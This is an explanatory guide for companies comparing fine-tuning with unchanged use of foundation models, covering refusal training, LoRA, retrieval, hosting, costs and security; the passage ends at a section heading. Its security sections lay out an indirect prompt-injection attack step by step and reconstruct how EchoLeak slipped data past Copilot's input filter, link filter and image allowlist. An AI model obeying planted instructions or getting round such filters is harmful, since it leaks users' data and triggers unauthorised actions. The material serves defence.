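# Fine-tuning a foundation model or integrating it unchanged: security, safety and responsibilities for companies

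## Ways to build on a foundation model and what each one changes

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that other organisations adapt or build into products. Most companies that want an AI assistant start from one, because training such a model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power. They can integrate the model unchanged, building a system around it, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own smaller dataset. People use the word "customise" for both, although the two fail in different ways.

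Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, while instructions, documents and tools change the text it receives. A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses billions of weights to compute how probable each possible next token is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The output therefore depends on both the weights and the input text.

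### How a model learns to refuse

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the usual training sequence for a family of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In pre-training, Meta trained the largest model, which has 405 billion weights, to predict the next token across 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The pre-trained model held a great deal of information but did not yet behave like an assistant. It learned to do so in several rounds of post-training, which taught it to imitate good answers and favour the kind of answer that people preferred, and which also included the safety training.

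In safety training, developers mix ordinary requests and helpful answers with harmful requests and refusals, then adjust the weights to make refusals more probable after harmful requests. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses only 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, each paired with one of eight stock refusals, and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. Training goes through these 160 examples three times, in batches of eight, which makes 60 adjustments to the weights.

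Refusal is thus a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge, and further training can weaken it even when the training data is harmless. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on flat refusals. After training on 256 of them, the model complied with 3% of the harmful prompts in the AdvBench set, but with only 48% of the prompts in XSTest-Safe, which sound alarming but are harmless. After 2,048, it complied with 1% of the harmful prompts and 16% of the harmless ones. When the researchers instead used 256 answers that explained the problem without a stock refusal, the model complied with 2% of the AdvBench prompts and 71% of the harmless ones. On a second set of harmful prompts, however, it complied with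 6%, compared with 2% after flat refusals. Developers can also adjust the balance between safety and usefulness directly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the training objective as α times the error on harmful requests plus (1 − α) times the error on harmless ones, so a larger α puts more weight on safety and may make the model less useful.

A safety filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Meta released one, Llama Guard 3, alongside Llama 3. Because a filter is separate from the model's weights, fine-tuning the model does not change the filter, and a company that downloads only the model does not get the filter.

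### Instructions, documents and tools

The simplest thing to add is an instruction, or prompt, such as "answer only questions about motor insurance", which the company's software places ahead of each user's message. Developers train models to rank messages by where they come from, so that a standing instruction outweighs what a user types. This ranking is another learned tendency, and some models follow it better than others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these two open-weight models generally followed it less well than OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI concluded that a company may be less able to use a system message, the highest-ranking kind of instruction, to stop jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) in these models.

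With retrieval, the company keeps its documents in a searchable store. When a request arrives, software finds the passages closest to the question and adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model uses both to write an answer. If a policy's wording changes, the company replaces the document and doesn't need to train the model.

Giving an unaltered model access to documents can make it less safe, even when the documents are respectable. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five fairly small open-weight models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Without documents, Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of them accurately. When a document in its input contained the answer, it answered 41.3% accurately, and Ministral-3-8B went from 26.0% to 90.7%. Irrelevant documents lowered the figure (to 0.3% for Llama), partly because the models replied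 that the documents did not contain the information. Accurate answers are not necessarily harmful, and three automated judges flagged fewer answers as harmful than were accurate, but for every model the harmful share was highest when the answer was in the documents.

It is less clear whether harmless documents also make a model's answers less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with documents that Llama Guard rated safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser only partly confirm this. In their tests, documents on the right topic but without the answer raised harmful output markedly in Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly in Phi-4-14B, but in the other three models it stayed near the baseline or fell below it. Some of the disagreement may come from Llama Guard, which Meta trained mainly on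 model responses. An and colleagues themselves doubted its accuracy on documents. Either way, testing a model's safety without documents does not show how it will behave with a company's documents in its input.

Tool use lets a model call software that reads data or takes actions. The model writes a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a claim number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Tool use does not change the model's weights, but it raises the stakes because a mistake can now cause a wrong payment instead of just a wrong sentence. An outsider may also be able to trigger such a payment by planting instructions in a document (prompt injection).

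### Training the model further

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and desired answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gives the desired tokens a low probability. This sum doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so if a company trains a model on old letters that repeat a mistake, the model becomes more likely to make that mistake.

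Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on scores instead of desired answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a procedure in which the company customising the model uploads a set of prompts and writes a grader, a program that gives each response a number. The training software samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, adjusts the weights to favour the responses that scored well, and repeats the process. The results depend heavily on the grader. If it rewards a courteous tone but doesn't check the figures, courteous letters with wrong figures will score highly and the model will produce more of them.

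With either method, a company can let training adjust every weight, which is called full fine-tuning. This takes a lot of memory because the training software must store both each weight and the running figures it uses to adjust that weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory for training GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, at 1.2 terabytes. Each task also produces a complete new copy of the model, which is 350 gigabytes for GPT-3.

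Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It keeps each original grid of weights W fixed and adds a correction, W′ = W + BA, where B and A are two thin grids, together called an adapter. Training changes only the adapter. (Most versions also multiply BA by a constant.) B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training. According to the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, one grid in the 8-billion-weight model measures 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, meaning that the thin grids are 16 numbers wide, its adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights. Adapters for all seven grids in each of the model's 32 layers have about 42 million weights in total, roughly 0.5% of the number in the model.

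The half-percent figure can be misleading, because B and A multiplied together correct all 16.8 million numbers in that grid, and companies can merge the correction into the model permanently. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. For reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough, which is about 3 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA may keep a model somewhat closer to the original, since *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which it shifted a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did. A company should still treat a model with an adapter as a changed model.

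### Whether the weights change, and who runs the model

A company's choice of whether to fine-tune a model is separate from its choice of host, meaning whoever runs the model on their computers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains that developers of closed models have let customers fine-tune them through an online interface without giving them access to the weights. Cloud companies offer a similar service for open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announces that one such service now also covers gpt-oss-120b and eleven others. A company can also download an open-weight model and run it unchanged on its own servers.

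| | Weights | Safety filters | Logs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, outside host | Host holds them; the company cannot alter them | Host often runs some; the company can add its own | Host decides what it keeps, within the contract; the company can record its own requests and answers | Host sets the schedule and the retirement date |
| Fine-tuned, outside host | Host holds them; the company chooses the training data | Host often runs some; the company can add its own | As above, and the host also handles the training data | Host decides how long the base model and the tuned version stay available |
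| Unchanged, company's own servers | Company holds a copy and could alter it | Only what the company installs | Company | Company; nothing changes until it installs a new version |
| Fine-tuned, company's own servers | Company holds the changed version | Only what the company installs | Company, including training records | Company; a new base model means training again |

Documents and tools have no row because a company can add them to any of the four approaches, and their risks apply in each case.

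Companies are most likely to be unprepared for the differences in the filter column. Closed models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring, whereas open-weight models often come only as files, and the company that runs them has to supply the rest. This is the main warning in joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* and Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, notes that contractual protection may be missing as well. A company that trains the model further also cannot rely on the developer's published safety results, because safety properties do not automatically transfer to derived versions, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for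 Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

A company that uses an outside host avoids much of that work, but the host decides when the model is retired. OpenAI states that it gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. However, its schedule lists GPT-4.1 with notice on 14 October 2026 and shutdown on 14 January 2027, three months later. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model. OpenAI is also winding down self-serve fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers cannot start new jobs, so a company that loses a tuned model after that date cannot train a successor through the same service. A model on the company's own servers stays unchanged, including its flaws, until the company replaces it.

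### An insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer wants an assistant for its claims department and is considering three ordinary versions. The figures are also invented.

Version A is a hosted, unchanged model with retrieval over the insurer's policy documents. When a claims handler asks whether a policy covers storm damage to a fence, the software fetches the relevant clauses and the host's model drafts an answer. The risk depends largely on what the document store contains. If someone adds the fraud team's notes on how people stage accidents, the model's input may contain the answer when a user asks how to stage one. Every model in *RAG-Safety-Bench* did worst when its input contained the answer to the harmful question.

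Version B has the same weights and host as version A but adds tools that can update claims and start payments. Suppose the model misreads a £500 excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears) as £50. In version A the handler receives a wrong sentence and may catch the error, but in version B the insurer may already have paid £450 too much.

Version C is an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, which the insurer fine-tunes on 20,000 past letters and runs on its own servers. The letters average 500 tokens each, or about 10 million in total. Thinking Machines estimates that supervised training supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so a rank-16 adapter with 42 million weights should have ample capacity for the letters. Everything in the letters becomes training material, including customers' details and old errors. The insurer also has to install its own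 filters, keep its own logs and decide when to replace the model.

Moving from A to B changes only what the system can do. Moving from A to C changes the model, its weights and its host. If version C gives worse answers or refuses less, the insurer can't tell from that comparison whether fine-tuning on its letters is the cause. To find out, it would have to run the same 8-billion-parameter model, before fine-tuning, on the same servers.

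## Deciding whether fine-tuning is needed

Fine-tuning makes sense when a company can name something that the unchanged model does badly, has failed to fix it by changing the model's input, and has evidence that training would do better. Three questions, taken in order, establish this:

1. Is the gap one of facts, format, skill, cost, speed or where the data may go?
2. How well does the unchanged model perform on the company's own task with a good prompt and retrieval?
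3. Which part of the remaining gap can only training close?

### Naming the gap

| Gap | Example from a claims department | Try first | When training may be needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The assistant quotes last year's flood limit | Retrieval | The subject is so unfamiliar that the model misuses the right documents |
| Format | Some letters lack a claim number | Clear instructions, examples, a software check | A small model keeps breaking the format |
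| Skill | The assistant confuses storm damage with wear | Better instructions, a stronger model | Experts can label good answers but can't write down the rule |
| Cost | The bill grows with every document | A shorter prompt, a smaller unchanged model | The task is narrow and the volume high |
| Speed | A caller waits too long for an answer | A smaller unchanged model | The smaller model is too inaccurate |
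| Data location | Medical reports may not leave the network | An unchanged open-weight model on the company's servers | The best model those servers can run is too weak |

A company can keep sensitive data in-house by running an unchanged open-weight model itself, as Cooley points out. Data location is therefore mainly a reason to change where the model is hosted, though companies often treat it as a reason to fine-tune.

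### Measuring a prompt with retrieval

For factual questions, retrieval usually works better than fine-tuning. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on BMW's car manuals and its internal tickets about vehicle faults. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3 unchanged, with retrieval, after fine-tuning, and with both. For the manuals, it used 13,936 question-and-answer pairs for training and 1,417 others for testing. Retrieval consistently gave more accurate answers than fine-tuning, and with retrieval the open-weight Llama models performed about as well as the proprietary GPT models.

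Retrieval made each request more expensive, because it adds passages to the input, but it lowered the total cost once the researchers counted the human work around each answer. Their formula for the expected cost of one solved question is

(G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S)).

G is the cost of generating an answer, V the cost of checking it and H the cost of answering by hand. S is the share of answers that are correct, and R is the chance that a user tries again after a wrong answer instead of giving up. Sturm and colleagues set V at $0.10 and H at $1. If nobody tries again, R is zero and the total cost is G + V + H(1 − S). In that case, if retrieval doubles the cost of generating an answer from one cent to two but raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90%, the total falls from $0.61 to $0.22. A weak system can also cost more than no system. On the fault tickets, which are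 full of abbreviations and part numbers, they put one unchanged model at $1.43 per solved question, compared with $1 for a person working alone.

This comparison somewhat favours retrieval. The fine-tuned models had to learn facts from sample questions, while retrieval supplied the source text, and the GPT models went through the training data only once. GPT-4o both wrote the questions and judged the answers, and all four models are now old. The result is good evidence about gaps in factual knowledge but little evidence about format or skill. Fine-tuning cut GPT-4o's average answer on the manuals from 166 tokens to 26, but the prompts set no length limit, so an instruction to be brief might have achieved much of that reduction.

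Retrieval can still fail when a model has never seen anything like the material. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose proprietary type system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, the pass rate on C3's internal coding tests was 11%. With agents and tools added, frontier models reached about 60%, but each response took about two minutes. C3 published these figures to explain why it trains its own models, so they are not a neutral comparison.

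A low score with retrieval does not by itself justify training. Someone has to read the wrong answers and check which passages the model received. If the search software fetched the wrong passage, the company should fix the search. If the model received the right passage but still answered wrongly, the company should try a clearer prompt or a stronger model before considering training.

### What training can add

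The case for fine-tuning is strongest for narrow, repetitive tasks, where a small trained model can replace a large prompted one. Preply, a language-tutoring company, wanted to track which of 34 grammar concepts its learners used in lessons and whether they used them correctly. In its pilot, it sent each request to GPT-5.4 with a 3,810-token prompt that explained every concept, but doing this for all its learners would have cost too much. Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) describe in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* how Preply then used LoRA to train a Qwen3.5 model with only 0.8 billion weights. They compared the models on 689 human-annotated learner utterances, and counted an annotation as correct only if the concept, the exact words and the verdict all matched the human annotation.

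| Model | Share of its annotations that were correct | Share of the correct annotations that it found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 67.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, unchanged | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained on GPT-5.4's raw annotations | 56.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained on reviewed and added examples | 82.7% | 85.2% |

The small model's success depended on its training data. When Preply trained it on GPT-5.4's raw annotations, it did worse than GPT-5.4. Preply trained the better version on about 187,000 examples. In roughly half of them, GPT-5.4 had reviewed its earlier annotations with the help of grammar software. The rest were synthetic sentences added to cover rare concepts and mistakes. A company that has only unreviewed past work should expect results closer to the fourth row than the fifth.

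Only the small models had problems with format. Software could read every answer from the two GPT models but failed to read 75% to 92% of the answers from the unchanged 0.8-billion-weight model. After training, it failed to read only one answer in 2,977 on a second test set. The same training recipe did not work for an older Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. Software still could not read 57% of that model's answers, even though its training error had fallen smoothly.

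Because the trained model had learned the definitions of the concepts, Preply could shorten the prompt to 375 tokens. The shorter prompt and the smaller model cut the running cost to 6.2% of GPT-5.4's. This figure covers only the recurring computing for this step. It excludes transcription, the earlier correction of each sentence and the requests that the system passes back to GPT-5.4 when the small model fails.

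If a company later decides to train a model, its work on prompts can supply the training data. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, recommends developing the behaviour with prompts on a large model, watching it on live requests, and training a small model only when the behaviour has settled. Wang trained Qwen3-8B on 11,600 recorded decisions by GPT-5.4-nano. The trained model agreed with the recorded decisions 91.3% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4-nano agreed with them only 72.7% of the time when it ran on the same prompts again. The trained model's median response time was also about 2.5 times shorter. However, agreement with the recorded decisions doesn't establish accuracy, because a small model can learn to repeat the larger model's mistakes consistently.

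The case for training small models is stronger when a network has no outside connection. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) covers models trained to extract relationships from text, such as who employs whom. Models with fewer than a billion weights could do this offline on an ordinary processor, without sending text to a third party. The paper adds that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, since data can still leak from logs and disks.

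Much larger training projects exist, but few companies can copy them. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information, first tried commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning. Its models improved on the targeted tasks but got worse at others. The company then trained an open-weight Qwen model on 200 billion tokens and put it through several stages of post-training. Computing for the final run cost less than $450,000, but the company's chief technology officer said the whole two-year effort cost roughly $40 million. The resulting model accounts for 5% to 10% of model use in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, and commercial models still account for much of the rest.

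The training run is often a small part of the cost of a modest project, too. At the prices Sturm and colleagues used, training GPT-4o on the BMW manuals would cost about $13. Hosting the trained model would cost $1.70 an hour, or about $286 a week, whether or not anyone used it.

### Reasons to leave the model unchanged

An unchanged model is easier to correct, because an employee can usually fix an error by editing the prompt or replacing a document. If fine-tuning introduced the error, the company may have to find the training examples that caused it, retrain the model and repeat its tests.

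Leaving the weights unchanged also preserves the refusals the developer trained into the model, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken. It also makes upgrades simpler. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that a new model version can force them to pay for training again. Prompts do not transfer perfectly either, and some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. But rewriting a prompt is usually less work than fine-tuning again.

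Of those 20 teams, 14 used models without any further training. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for selected clients, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning. Speed seemed to matter, since three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had tuned their models. Pan and colleagues found the teams partly through their own professional network and warn against treating these shares as fixed rates for the industry.

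EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), a larger study by the EU's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries, nearly two-thirds of which already used generative AI. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 38% of respondents used retrieval, 21% used fine-tuning and 27% used neither. Most of the insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so the 21% probably includes many trials that no customer has encountered. Both studies suggest that a minority of companies use fine-tuning, though the practice is not rare.

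### Where companies can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

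OpenAI told developers that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions and formats much better and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Preply's results support the claim about formats but contradict the one about cost, at least for a narrow task at high volume. However, the cheap model Preply used was an open-weight one that OpenAI's service never offered.

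Other hosts still offer fine-tuning, with varying limits:

- Microsoft will accept training jobs for GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and run the tuned models until 14 October 2027. In May 2026 Microsoft also announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, with restricted access.
- Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning for Gemini. In June 2026 the list of supported models included Gemini 3.5 Flash but no Pro model newer than 2.5, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026).
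- Amazon's Bedrock service offers tuning for several of Amazon's Nova models. The only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, although AWS's *Models at a glance* shows that customers can use Claude Opus 5.5 there unchanged.
- For open-weight models, AWS runs a managed training service that covers gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises training for Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and Microsoft charges by the token to train open models. One of its customers, the property company CoStar, chose a Mistral model with 3 billion weights for high-volume home searches.

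A company that wants a closed model therefore often has to choose between using the newest version unchanged and fine-tuning an older one. It also depends on the developer to offer a successor that it can fine-tune. In April 2026, a customer asked on Google's forum, in a post titled *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to replace a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was in daily use. Google had scheduled the model's shutdown for June, and the customer could not yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model.

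Open-weight models reduce this dependence. If one host stops offering training, a company that has kept its training data can train the same base model elsewhere. It can also move the model it has already trained if its contract lets it download the weights or adapter. An open-weight model is therefore now the safer default for new projects that need training. The closing of OpenAI's service doesn't affect projects that can use a model without training it.

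### The insurer's choice

The insurer's version A answers claims handlers' questions about what policies cover. The model lacks facts about the policies, and those facts change whenever the insurer rewrites one. Suppose the insurer tests the unchanged model on 300 past questions, and it answers 190 correctly without documents and 276 with them. Staff review the 24 remaining failures and find that the search fetched the wrong clause in 15, the policy documents contradicted each other in six, and the model misread the right clause in three. Better search and consistent documents could fix 21 of these failures, while training the model to read clauses better would fix three at most, so version A is enough without fine-tuning.

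Letters to customers are a less obvious case, because the insurer has 20,000 old ones and wants new ones to sound the same. But tone is a matter of format, and giving the hosted model a prompt with a page of style rules and three good letters may be enough. The insurer should try that before fine-tuning a model.

Version C becomes reasonable if the letters concern injuries, the medical reports are not allowed to leave a closed network, and the servers there can run a model of at most 8 billion weights. Even then, the insurer should first test that model unchanged, with the same prompt and documents. If handlers accept 60% of the unchanged model's drafts without edits, and 90% after it is trained on letters that staff have checked, the insurer has a reason to train. It should still retrieve the policy terms, because the training letters contain old limits.

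Cost could also justify a model like version C, but only at sufficient volume. Suppose the insurer pays a host 2p per document to sort 200,000 incoming documents a month, or £48,000 a year. If a small trained model cut that to a sixteenth, as Preply's did, the insurer would save about £45,000 a year. Checking the training data, testing the model and maintaining it could easily cost £150,000 a year, so the insurer should keep paying the host. With two million documents a month, the saving would be about £450,000 a year, which would more than cover those costs.

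## Securing the system around an unchanged model

The insurer's version A keeps all the refusals the developer trained into the model, but these cover requests that look harmful, such as asking how to stage an accident. Looking up a claim, summarising a medical report and paying a repair bill look like ordinary work, so the model will usually do them even when the instruction comes from an outsider. The damage then depends on the system around the model: which documents the model can read, which tools it can call, and what other software checks before an action goes through.

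OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, keeps a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means a system has more tools, wider permissions or more freedom to act than its job requires. All three risks can arise even if a company does not change the model's weights.

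### How instructions reach a model through a document

Suppose the insurer lets its assistant read claimants' documents as well as its own policies. An attack could then run like this:

1. A claimant emails a repair estimate. Somewhere in it, perhaps in white text on a white page, is a sentence meant for the assistant.
2. The insurer's software extracts the text, including the hidden sentence, and adds it to the document store.
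3. Days later a handler asks about the claim, and the search software fetches the passage because it matches the question.
4. The software joins the insurer's standing instruction, the handler's question and the passage into one input.
5. The model computes its answer from the whole input. If the hidden sentence shifts the probabilities enough, the answer serves the claimant instead of the handler.

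The claimant needs no account or password, only a way to get a document into the store. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

The weak point is step 4. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an outsider types a database command into a web form and badly written software runs it. Programmers learned to send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. But a language model receives instructions and material to read as one sequence of tokens, with nothing to mark which is which.

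Developers can train a model to give more weight to the standing instruction, and companies can put markers around text from outside. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither rules it out. David C therefore treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that outsiders may always be able to mislead, and doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

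If the model has tools, the same hidden sentence can cause an action. In version B, the model may write a valid payment call, which the payment software will carry out. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. The first three entries in OWASP's separate list for agents (2025) describe the stages of such an attack. As TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises them, malicious content changes an agent's goal, the agent misuses a legitimate tool, and it reuses or leaks access inherited from someone else.

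### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security privately told Microsoft about a flaw, EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal data by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts. It did not alter the model's weights. It got past three safeguards, all of them outside the model:

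- An input filter looked for injected instructions. The email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient, so the filter let it through.
- An output filter removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers, but it missed one of the less common ways of writing a link.
- The application refused to load images from unapproved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would itself fetch material from elsewhere, and this service passed the request on.

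The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot then wrote confidential details into the address of an image, and when the application tried to load the image, it sent those details to the outsider's server. The employee didn't click on anything, and Copilot's answer didn't mention the email.

The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Microsoft finished repairing the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, but they also had no public warning during the months the flaw was open, a trade-off companies accept when an outside provider runs the system.

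Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone getting data theft by prompt injection to work in a production system. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, considered it less novel, an extension of a type of attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. He says all of those products combined private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The trifecta is a useful test for a design because this kind of theft fails if any one of the three elements is missing, however persuasive the injected text is.

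### How often injection succeeds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, breaks down its prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and whether its safeguards are on. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers Claude Opus 4.8, and an earlier VentureBeat article covers Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports results from a separate benchmark, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and, for newer models, in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Where the table gives a number of attempts, the percentage is the share of cases in which at least one of those attempts worked.

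| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| | | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browsing, 129 environments | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
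| | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ too much to compare all the rows, but the results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers usually succeeded if they had enough attempts. A company therefore learns little from a model's injection rate unless the test resembles its own system.

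Attackers are more likely to succeed if they try repeatedly, but the gain is smaller than it would be if attempts were independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in 99% of cases (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The measured figure was 63%, probably because the model resists attacks consistently in some situations and fails easily in others.

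Progress since then has been fast. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included, with a caveat worth reading before switching. But newer models aren't always more resistant. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked injection less effectively than earlier versions, and that a reassuring headline made this easy to miss.

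In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct attacks through chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second kind of attack is the one that matters for a company whose assistant reads other people's documents.

These results are evidence against treating injection as hopeless, but other controls are still needed. Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also choose their methods after seeing which ones fail. Even a low success rate produces incidents at high volume. If the insurer's assistant reads 200,000 incoming documents a month, one in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of the hostile ones succeed, an injection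 would work two or three times a year.

Public records contain surprisingly few prompt injection incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten if risks were ranked only by the number of recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count could also be low because criminals still have easier ways to steal data. The evidence on excessive agency is firmer. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, whose company sells security for AI agents, says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. A company with a limited budget should therefore start by limiting what its assistant can do.

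### Limiting what the model can read

As a first control, the search software passes a document to the model only if the person asking is allowed to open it. This stops the assistant from retrieving another department's medical report in a motor claims handler's session, whether the request comes from the handler or from an injected instruction.

Ordinary software has to make this check, because an instruction telling the model to keep medical reports from motor handlers would only be more text in the input. Models can accept false claims about who has authorised what. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

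Most of the work is upkeep. The document store has to copy the access rights of every system that feeds it and remove access promptly when someone changes jobs. Old permissions are also often too broad. If every handler can open all 400,000 claim files, an injection can reach all of them even when the access check works correctly. EchoLeak could expose data through Copilot even though Copilot had access only to what the employee could open.

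Reddy and Gujral suggest a second rule that sorts documents by origin. The assistant answers from internal documents by default, uses outside material only when the user asks for it, and never mixes the two in one answer. This would have kept the hostile email out when a user asked about internal projects. However, claims work depends on outside documents, so the insurer would lose useful answers if it applied the rule everywhere. The software may also mislabel an outside document as internal, for example if a handler saves a claimant's estimate in a shared folder.

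### Limiting what the model can do

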